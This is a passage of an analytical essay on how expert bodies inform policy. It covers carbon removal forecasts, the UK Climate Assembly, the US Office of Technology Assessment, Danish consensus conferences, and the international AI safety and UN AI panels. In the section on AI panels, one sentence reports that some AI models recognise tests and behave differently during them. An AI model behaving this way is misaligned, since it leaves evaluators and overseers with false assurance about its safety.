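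Progress elsewhere has been slow too. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, estimate that BECCS removed 0.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, down from 0.61 million in 2023. All of the 2025 removal came from three plants in the United States, none of which burns wood. Removal fell mainly because a plant in Illinois stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

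These figures also do not subtract the emissions that the removal process causes. If analysts count only the emissions from capturing and burying the carbon dioxide, up to 98% of the removal remains. If they include the crops, the land and the ethanol production, a plant emits 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captures, by one estimate.

BECCS would have to grow by about 39% a year for 25 years to reach even 2 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the low end of the 2014 range. Plants now operating or under construction could bring it to 4.8 million tonnes a year by 2030 if they all work as planned. Earlier plans fell short. The first edition of Smith and colleagues' report series projected that all the newer removal methods together would exceed 11 million tonnes in 2025, but they reached only 2.0 million. A major reason was that local opposition halted a pipeline that would have carried carbon dioxide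 from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest.

### Whether the scenarios steered policy

The scenarios seem to have influenced targets much more than the construction of carbon removal plants. If they had made BECCS look settled, Drax would have found it easier to get paid for it. This counts against the strongest reading of Beck and Mahony, in which authoritative pathways help bring about the futures they describe. But it makes Anderson and Peters's warning more serious, because governments have kept targets that depend on removal without paying for much of it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that nearly all pathways to 1.5°C still include some form of carbon removal.

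Modellers can fairly reply that low deployment does not refute their scenarios, because they projected what would be cheapest if governments adopted strong climate policies, and most governments did not. This dependence on assumed conditions is also the drawback of using such projections to set targets, since a target can remain in place for decades after those conditions have failed to hold.

It is harder to show that the promise of removal made governments cut emissions more slowly. Global emissions had been rising for decades before BECCS appeared in any scenario, and nobody can observe how governments would have behaved without it. The British government insists that removals are no substitute for cuts, but the *Independent Review of Greenhouse Gas Removals Annex*, from a review the government commissioned, warns that removal that appears unlimited could encourage complacency.

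Responsibility for relying on BECCS is hard to assign. The modellers explored the technology, the panel assessed their work, and governments cited the panel. Each can truthfully say that somebody else made the choice. In Bovens's terms, there was no single actor whom a forum could question about the whole decision.

The public had a say on the Drax plant, but only on narrow matters. The Environment Agency consulted the public three times, according to its *Environmental permit variation granted to Drax Power Limited*. The agency must by law issue a permit to any applicant who meets the legal requirements, so people could object to pollution from the plant but could not get the permit refused by arguing that Britain should not rely on BECCS.

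### What the UK Climate Assembly chose

A group of British citizens had already considered that broader question. After Parliament passed the net zero law, six House of Commons committees commissioned a citizens' assembly on how to meet the target, according to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2020) describes how more than 100 randomly selected people began meeting in Birmingham in January 2020 for an assembly that lasted five months. The Involve Foundation, a charity that promotes public participation, led the work. Two philanthropic organisations helped fund it but had no say in how it ran or what it covered.

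The members considered six ways of removing greenhouse gases. They heard from Chris Stark of the Climate Change Committee, who set out the evidence and the range of views, and from two advocates, the independent Bill Spence and Douglas Parr of Greenpeace. They questioned each speaker, discussed the methods and voted by secret ballot. On one ballot, they voted on whether each method should be part of Britain's path to net zero. On a second, they ranked the methods, with five points for a first choice and none for a sixth.

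| Method | Agreed it should be used | First choice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests and better forest management | 99% | 83% | 476 |
| Restoring peatlands and wetlands | 85% | 3% | 319 |
| Using wood in construction | 82% | 6% | 255 |
| Storing more carbon in soil | 62% | 0% | 204 |
| BECCS | 42% | 4% | 137 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide directly from air | 42% | 4% | 106 |

The modelled scenarios included BECCS because it was cheap under the models' assumptions. Assembly members considered other things, and liked forests for wildlife, flood protection and the pleasure of walking in them. They worried that stored carbon dioxide might leak, and that people would treat BECCS as a "magic solution" and pay less attention to cutting emissions. Anderson and Peters had raised the same concern in 2016. Some members still wanted more research, in case Britain needed the technology later.

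In the vote on BECCS, 42% agreed with using it, 36% disagreed and the rest were undecided, so the result was not a clear rejection. With about 100 ballots, the margin of error on the 42% is roughly ten percentage points. A second random group might have produced a narrow majority in favour.

The exercise had other limits. Members spent less time on removal than on most other subjects, and some asked how much land and money it would take to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the experts could not give precise figures. Members also voted on each method separately. Their recommendations on flying and farming would leave 45 to 55 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to remove by 2050, but nobody asked them to choose a combination of methods that could remove that much, as a modeller would have to do.

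The removal ballot also did not cover how far people today should rely on later carbon removal instead of cutting emissions now. In the models, the discount rate largely determines that trade-off. A citizens' assembly could reasonably discuss it, because it depends on how much risk it is acceptable for one generation to leave to the next, and engineers have no special authority on that.

A government-funded research centre has studied public views of removal, but the government's own annual survey mainly measures awareness. In 2025, 63% of respondents had heard of greenhouse gas removals, and 12% said they knew a lot or a fair amount about them. The government plans to add more questions when awareness increases. The assembly's experience suggests the government need not wait, since most members reached a view on each method after a short course of evidence and discussion.

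## Technology assessment for legislatures and citizens

Two public institutions studied the future effects of technology without giving experts any power to decide. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) laid out options for Congress. The Danish Board of Technology went further and let ordinary citizens question the experts and write the conclusions, much as Britain's Climate Assembly later did. Politicians closed the OTA in 1995 and dissolved the Danish Board in 2011.

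### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. One senator had complained that committees often had to take advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the founding law required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

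A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director for up to six years but could dismiss the director sooner.

A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. For a major study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and hired contractors. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* reported in 1984 that the office completed 15 to 20 assessments a year and that the board had to approve each before release.

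The Office of Technology Assessment set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, argued that this suited Congress better than the advice of the National Academies, whose panels usually try to agree on a recommendation. Many members want the pros and cons so they can make up their own minds. But someone still has to choose which options and effects to study. Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation, complained that the office's work could make policy analysis look objective and hide such value judgements.

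### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to counter the whole Soviet missile force, partly with weapons in space. It was far more ambitious than the defence that Clinton and Congress fought over in 1995.

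Two congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment to assess missile defence. Its report, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), was intended to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It presented the case for and against the Strategic Defense Initiative and described five possible research programmes, from deploying existing technology early to studying new technology slowly with no fixed date for a decision. The analysts did take a position on some questions, and concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it.

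Congress then ordered a second study, on whether the system would work, survive an attack and have reliable software. Its 18-member advisory panel included executives from defence contractors, scientists from weapons laboratories, and critics such as Richard Garwin, who later sat on the Rumsfeld Commission. SDI's chief scientist was invited as an observer. Panel members criticised the work but did not have to endorse it.

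In *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment judged that, on optimistic assumptions, the military might be able to deploy a first version of a missile defence between 1995 and 2000. It might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. The analysts were more worried about the software. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and correction, but nobody could use a missile defence under realistic conditions before a war. They therefore saw a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, meaning a loss of at least 90% of performance, the first time it was needed. The report included a reply from SDI officials, who said that adequate testing would be possible and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely.

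The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* warned of a "significant" probability that a missile defence system would fail catastrophically in its first real use, and explained "significant" only as large enough to take seriously. In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times, summarising a Washington Post story, reported in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* that the system would "likely" fail catastrophically. On the scale US intelligence analysts now use, "likely" means at least 55%, whereas Congress might reasonably take a 10% risk of such a failure seriously. A numerical range would have been harder to misreport. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

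OTA gave Congress the classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what the public could read. The Pentagon never agreed to release three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA published those chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions, and complained that the Pentagon's position "stifles rational public debate". Congress had its own experts, but the executive branch still controlled much of their evidence.

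### Slowness, bias and abolition

The public version of the SDI study appeared about 29 months after Congress ordered it. Other assessments often took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often came well after Congress had decided. His criticism is fair for studies tied to a particular bill, but it applies less to the SDI study, which came out several years before the deployment decision planned for the early 1990s. The office also gave briefings and testimony during its long studies.

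Critics had accused OTA of favouring Democrats since at least 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that many of its studies reflected Senator Edward Kennedy's interests and views. The dispute grew in 1984 over an earlier OTA paper on missile defence by the physicist Ashton Carter. The Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit SDI, although it considered OTA's quality controls as careful as those of OTA's sister agencies. OTA's director asked three experts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. The foundation regarded all three as unsympathetic to strategic defence.

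An unfavourable finding about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is not evidence of bias, and the later study had a varied panel and printed the programme's objections. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment had a better case that Democrats had more control over which questions it studied. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House throughout the office's working life. Republicans had equal seats on the board, but a Republican who wanted a study usually needed a Democratic chair to request it.

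Republicans won both houses in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes Senate Republicans' view that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies did the same work. Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two houses agreed on 27 July 1995 to close the office. Its budget was about $22 million a year.

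The balanced board gave neither party control of the office's reports, but it could not protect the office's annual budget. The office therefore closed, although no forum had judged its forecasts to be bad.

### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has gradually taken over part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It began in 2002 with a trial study of fingerprint, face and similar identification systems for border control. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science team, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 staff to a projected 175 in 2025, more than OTA's legal limit of 143 employees. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations.

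Like OTA, GAO offers policy options in its assessments, but it has published only about five a year since 2019, roughly a third of OTA's rate or less. It has put much of its effort into shorter work, which partly answers the complaint about slowness. GAO is also harder to abolish, because Congress needs its audits, and its head serves a 15-year term. But it has no board of legislators devoted to technology assessment, so members have less reason to feel the work is theirs.

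Some members of Congress still want OTA back. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported in November that members of both parties had introduced another bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) supports a revival but argues that the main difficulty will be getting members to use the office. That seems right, since a new office would depend on the same annual vote that ended the old one.

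### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish parliament founded the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate and provide independent advice (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). The board borrowed its best-known method from American medicine. Americans developed the "consensus development conference" in 1977 so that experts could assess medical technologies (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*). The Danes replaced the experts on the panel with laypeople.

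The board held more than 20 such conferences between 1987 and 2011, with members chosen by lot, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. In practice, it usually invited a random sample of Danes and picked a varied panel from those who volunteered. The panels were therefore more diverse than a public meeting, but probably had a higher share of people with free time and an interest in the subject than Denmark as a whole.

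*The Danish Consensus Conference* describes panels of 12 to 16 people who spent two weekends learning the basics, deciding what to ask and helping to choose the experts. At a public conference lasting several days, they questioned the experts and then wrote a joint statement without settling disagreements by majority vote. The experts could correct the panel's facts but could not change its conclusions.

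In 1992 a panel considered the genetic manipulation of animals. The Context Institute, an American group that promotes sustainability, reports that the panel called engineering new pets "entirely unacceptable" but thought it ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. Scientists could have told the panel whether each use was feasible, but not which purposes justified altering an animal.

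The institute adds that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation, but it does not show how. A more specific example is parliament's decision, after the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. Parliament might have made the same decision without the conference.

For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament about the conferences, and concluded that public participation should assist decision-making and not replace it. Such interviews can show whether politicians noticed a conference, but they are weaker evidence that it changed a vote, because politicians have a reason to say they listened to the public.

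There is better evidence that the conferences tested the experts. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on things such as clean air. When the lay panel pressed the economists to justify the values behind their methods, the economists answered poorly. Reviewers trained as economists might have missed this problem.

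After the government dissolved the Danish Board of Technology in 2011, a private foundation took over its work and still runs consensus conferences. Parliament no longer has a public body of its own to organise them.

### Science courts

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the science court, in which scientists on opposing sides of a dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other in public. Scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result would act as judges, publishing findings of fact and leaving policy to politicians. At a Danish conference, by contrast, no expert had the task of attacking another's evidence.

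A presidential advisory group recommended testing a science court in 1976, but the government never set up a permanent one. The governor of Minnesota proposed one soon afterwards for a dispute about a high-voltage power line. That court never sat, partly because the protesting farmers wanted to discuss whether the state needed the line, and not only its health effects.

The farmers' complaint points to the main objection, that a court limited to facts leaves out much of what people disagree about. Its judges also cannot avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should require depends on how harmful a mistake would be, a problem known as inductive risk. Another objection is that scientists who argue to win will hide weaknesses in their own case. A trial between two sides can also make a fringe view look as credible as one that nearly all specialists hold. Whoever chooses the question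 and the judges could also influence the verdict.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the proposal for a science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but replaced the scientist judges with a jury of citizens. Her court would consider policy questions, so jurors could openly weigh the harm different errors could cause. She values the contest between experts because it exposes uncertainties and assumptions that they may leave out when they have to agree on a single report.

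Citizen jurors answer the objection about values well, but they increase the danger of false balance because they are less able than scientists to tell a strong case from a well-presented one. The court could reduce it by telling jurors how many specialists hold each view, though someone would have to count them fairly. OTA used a milder form of the same idea when it printed SDI officials' objections beside its own findings.

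### Whether experts make decisions more acceptable

Politicians may also consult experts in the hope that people will accept a decision more readily. Two political scientists tested whether this works in Finland in early 2025, using two experiments in an online survey of 2,546 people, and published the results in 2026. Each respondent read short descriptions in which the researchers randomly varied the issue and whether a report or proposal came from the government, university researchers or a think tank.

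The first experiment described a research report on inflation, climate change or immigration. The second described a proposal to ban lawful demonstrations about welfare cuts, climate change or immigration. Respondents answered on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows how much the average answer changed when the source was not the government.

| Question | University researchers | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
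| Is the report likely to be true? | +8.2 | −1.9 (not significant) |
| Should the government change policy because of it? | +3.0 | −7.5 |
| Is the ban acceptable? | +4.5 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Will Finns in general support the ban? | +1.5 (not significant) | +1.4 (not significant) |

Involving university researchers made the report more believable but had less effect on whether people wanted to act on it. The effect on belief was about 13 points for inflation, but only 5 for climate change and 7 for immigration, which divide Finns more. It was also about 8 points smaller when the report's conclusion matched what the respondent already thought, which suggests that experts help most when they contradict what people already think.

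Part of these results may reflect distrust of the particular government used for comparison. In the same survey, 58% of respondents were dissatisfied with its performance, and university researchers had no significant effect among its supporters. The study also included dozens of comparisons, a few of which would probably look significant by chance. People with little education were underrepresented, and Finns have unusually high trust in universities. None of the respondents read about a body like OTA, with legislators from both parties in charge.

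Other studies suggest that people care less about procedure than institutional designers might hope. Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found that respondents accepted a decision much more readily when it went their way, but that having influence over it generally made no difference. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, an experiment with 2,992 Finns, found that people trusted a citizens' jury on climate more after reading its recommendations and the reasons for them. Information about how the jury worked had no effect on general trust. Organisers who want public trust should therefore publish the panel's reasons prominently.

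How people judge an agency may also depend on its kind of expertise. In *What drives public acceptance of expert agencies?*, Fjørtoft and Michailidou examined Swedish news articles about EU agencies. The articles tended to judge agencies that relied on physics or chemistry by their expertise, and agencies that relied on social science or dealt with contested subjects by whether politicians controlled them. Bodies that forecast a technology's social effects would probably fall into the second group.

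The experiment on demonstrations shows why empirical legitimacy should not be treated as proof of normative legitimacy. Most respondents disliked the ban on lawful protest, and its average acceptability was only 23 out of 100. But attributing the ban to university researchers made it more acceptable.

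## International scientific panels on AI

The Office of Technology Assessment and the Danish Board of Technology each served one parliament. Two newer bodies assess AI for many governments: the International AI Safety Report, which Britain helps to run, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both summarise existing research instead of doing their own. Neither needs governments to approve its text, unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

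### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. Britain has also agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

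Yoshua Bengio, the chair, has final say over the report's wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which let the chair choose the writers and decide the scope and final text. Governments nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. Advisers who still disagreed with a near-final version could put their views in a footnote or an appendix.

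*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes a writing team of over 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts. Nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN then reviewed a full draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. The writers kept full discretion over the content, including which comments to use.

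These arrangements protect the writers from politicians but do less to hold them to account. The nominees comment before publication, so in Bovens's terms their comments are consultation rather than accountability.

Bengio's team published an interim version of its report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. A year between editions proved too long, so the team also issued short "key updates". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced the first in October 2025, and a second followed in November.

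### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its main rules are:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.
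- The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee.
- Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.
- The panel may not assess military AI.

The resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

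The Inquirer reported that Secretary-General António Guterres chose his list from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

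The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the panel can issue short briefs on particular subjects in the meantime. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect every member to endorse every point. But the report names no dissenters, so readers cannot tell which findings members disputed. The panel reports that it met once in person and over 60 times online, but it does not explain how members settled disagreements.

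The panel answers to a clearer forum than Bengio's team does. Its co-chairs must appear before the Assembly for discussion up to twice a year, and they present each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. Governments also have a possible sanction, because the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in its session starting in September 2027.

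The UN's scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report are not independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, which the panel cites as a source. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two bodies as two separate confirmations.

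### What the panels expect AI to do

The 2026 Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If it slows, they become useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities, so a minister cannot tell how likely acceleration is. The Rumsfeld Commission's missile warning also lacked probabilities.

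They also project the length of software tasks that AI agents will be able to complete, measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. At the time, agents completed 30-minute tasks about 80% of the time, and the length of task they could manage had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, they would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The UN panel estimates a doubling time of four to seven months.

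That range looks narrow, but it leads to very different futures. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

30 minutes × 2^(*m*/*d*)

By the end of 2030, a doubling time of seven months gives about 190 hours, or five working weeks, while a doubling time of four months gives over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

The probabilities in the Safety Report come from outside forecasters. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a top score of 88%, though the two figures may cover different sets of problems. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon make six years of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20%, and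 generalists with good forecasting records put it at 8%. The Safety Report gives both figures without choosing between them.

The UN panel says even less about likelihood. It expects early AI agents that can handle real-world tasks in the "short term", models capable of causal reasoning in the "medium term" and self-improving agents in the "long term", but gives no dates or probabilities.

| Statement | Form | Can anyone score it later? |
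|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: even chance of 75% on certain FrontierMath problems by 2030 | Probability | Yes, on the same problems |
| Safety Report: AI takes 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | Median forecast | Yes, by the size of the error |
| Safety Report: software tasks lasting days by 2030 if the trend continues | Projection | Barely, since a miss would only mean that the trend had stopped |
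| Safety Report: four paths to 2030 | Scenarios | No, but people can see which came closest |
| UN panel: causal reasoning in the "medium term" | Neither date nor probability | No |

The UN panel quotes one economic forecast with a target date, 1.2% a year by 2030, but describes it inconsistently. The main text gives the figure as AI's contribution to US productivity, while a footnote gives it as total productivity growth. Total growth can be checked against published estimates, but economists would disagree about how much of it came from AI.

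The International AI Safety Report and the OECD could make their forecasts easier to check without claiming to know more. If the report gave the OECD's four scenarios probabilities that added up to 100%, and the OECD defined the boundaries between them, anyone could score the forecasts in 2031.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than researchers can measure its effects. A government that waits for clear evidence of harm may act too late, but one that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules and then find them hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

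The UN panel cites evidence on AI and jobs that differs between the United States and Denmark, and a third country could not safely base its policy on either result. In the American study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of danger, but a government that applied the same standard to every conceivable risk would restrict almost everything.

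One addition to the decision rule for the pesticide shows what the choice depends on. As before, *p* is the probability of harm, *C* the cost of a needless restriction and *L* the cost of leaving a real harm alone. Let *s* be the share of that harm that will no longer be preventable once the evidence is clear. Waiting then costs *sL* instead of *L* if the risk is real, so the government should act now if

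*p* > *C*/(*C* + *sL*)

If a harm would be nine times as bad as a needless rule, and the government could prevent none of it after waiting, it should act once the risk passes 10%. The threshold rises to 18% if the government could still prevent half the harm after waiting, and to 53% if it could prevent 90%. The case for acting early therefore depends on how much harm could still be prevented later, as well as how likely the harm is. The calculation also assumes that an early rule would work, which is often in doubt.

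*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours inaction. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. Evidence also accumulates unevenly, because some risks are easier to study than others and companies control access to their systems. The paper supports using evidence in policy and recommends early rules that would produce more of it, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and allow outside risk assessments.

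The UN panel found that companies design most safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It also found that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a reassuring result may be weak evidence that a model is safe.

Opponents argue that weak evidence leads to bad rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some future risks consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and that technical advances may not lead to practical uses. Rules can also go out of date. If a law covers only models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power, better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models below that threshold. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developers might match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. Strict rules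 may also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. People who call for urgency can have interests in the outcome, as people who call for delay do.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument about rules that gather evidence. These rules do relatively little harm if the risk turns out to be small, and they produce evidence sooner for anyone who wants more proof. Their argument is weaker for bans or burdensome restrictions, where a mistake would do more damage. The historical comparison can mislead in those cases, because the fact that a company benefits from asking for evidence does not show that the evidence exists.

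### Representation and ties to AI companies

The UN panel is much more geographically balanced than most AI research. Eight of its members come from African countries, while the United States and China have two each, the maximum allowed. Most of the Safety Report's named writers work in North America or Europe, although governments elsewhere nominated many of its advisers. Nationality doesn't always indicate perspective, since a member may have spent their career abroad.

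Membership probably affects which harms a panel examines. Bengio's team narrowed its 2026 edition to risks that arise with the most advanced systems. The UN panel gave more space to languages that AI handles badly. In one case it describes, software translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, as "intravenous insecticides".

Company ties are harder to avoid. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members of the UN panel who work mainly for large US technology firms. The panel allows at most two members per affiliation, which prevents one company from dominating but does not limit the industry's total share. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that one Chinese member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

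The Safety Report's named writers do not work for the major AI developers, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. These companies can correct technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, and they also have an interest in how the report describes their products. Publishing their comments alongside the writers' replies would let outsiders assess how much the companies influenced the report, as Crippa and Bayer did for governments' influence on the climate panel.

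The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended that experts have no direct ties to industry or government. This would remove the clearest conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the newest systems best. A compromise would be to let company employees give evidence and review drafts, but not vote on the conclusions.

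### The US objection

The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that the panel was "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also objected that the selection was not transparent and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

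The charge of overreach is wrong about the panel's powers, because the panel can only publish assessments. The United States had also let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, although it had demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting.

The panel has nevertheless left itself open to some criticism. Despite its duty not to prescribe policy, it wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He is free to draw that lesson, but it settles the evidence dilemma in favour of acting early, and many people will take his view as the scientists' conclusion.

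The complaint about selection also has some merit. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so a government could not reject just one nominee. Ukraine abstained because of what it called the Russian nominee's close links to state institutions. Britain voted for the list but urged the panel to publish its rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Oweke points out that the resolution left these rules to the panel because governments could not agree on them.

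### Speed without shared ownership

Poorer countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, according to Oweke, who negotiated for 134 of them. Richer countries opposed any channel for political pressure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 states could amend the report before approving it, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. No single country could have vetoed the report, but any 14 members could have blocked its publication.

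Leaving out government approval was probably right for AI. A climate assessment takes five to seven years, and an AI report that took half as long would describe systems that few people still used. Approval would also have given Russia and China more power over the text, which the United States said it feared. Much of the evidence on AI is also new and contested, unlike the physical climate findings for which approval has worked best.

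No government has accepted the panel's findings. The 117 countries that voted for the panel approved its members before those members had written anything, so their negotiators can still reject any sentence in the report. The United States, whose companies build many of the leading models, can do so most easily.

Working quickly also makes the reports less accurate. The UN panel wrote in its summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in a later chapter it put the figure at roughly 60% of US employment, compared with 1940. A slower review would probably have caught the discrepancy. For the 2027 report, the panel could invite governments to comment publicly on a draft for a few weeks and publish its replies. Governments would then have to state their objections while the panel could still answer them, though they would not be bound by the findings.

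## The record of forecasts about AI

The International AI Safety Report took its probabilities from outside forecasters. How much governments should rely on such forecasters depends on what they are predicting. Anyone can check predictions of AI systems' test scores within a few years. Predictions of when AI will match people at nearly all work may take decades to check, and estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe may never be possible to score.

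### Test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and most of the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. They made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

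The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had outcomes by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
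| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters had in effect made the same mistake four times. This makes their record less damning, but it also means that a government can't guard against such mistakes by asking the same people more questions about AI.

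The forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among the superforecasters and 0.60 million among the specialists, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

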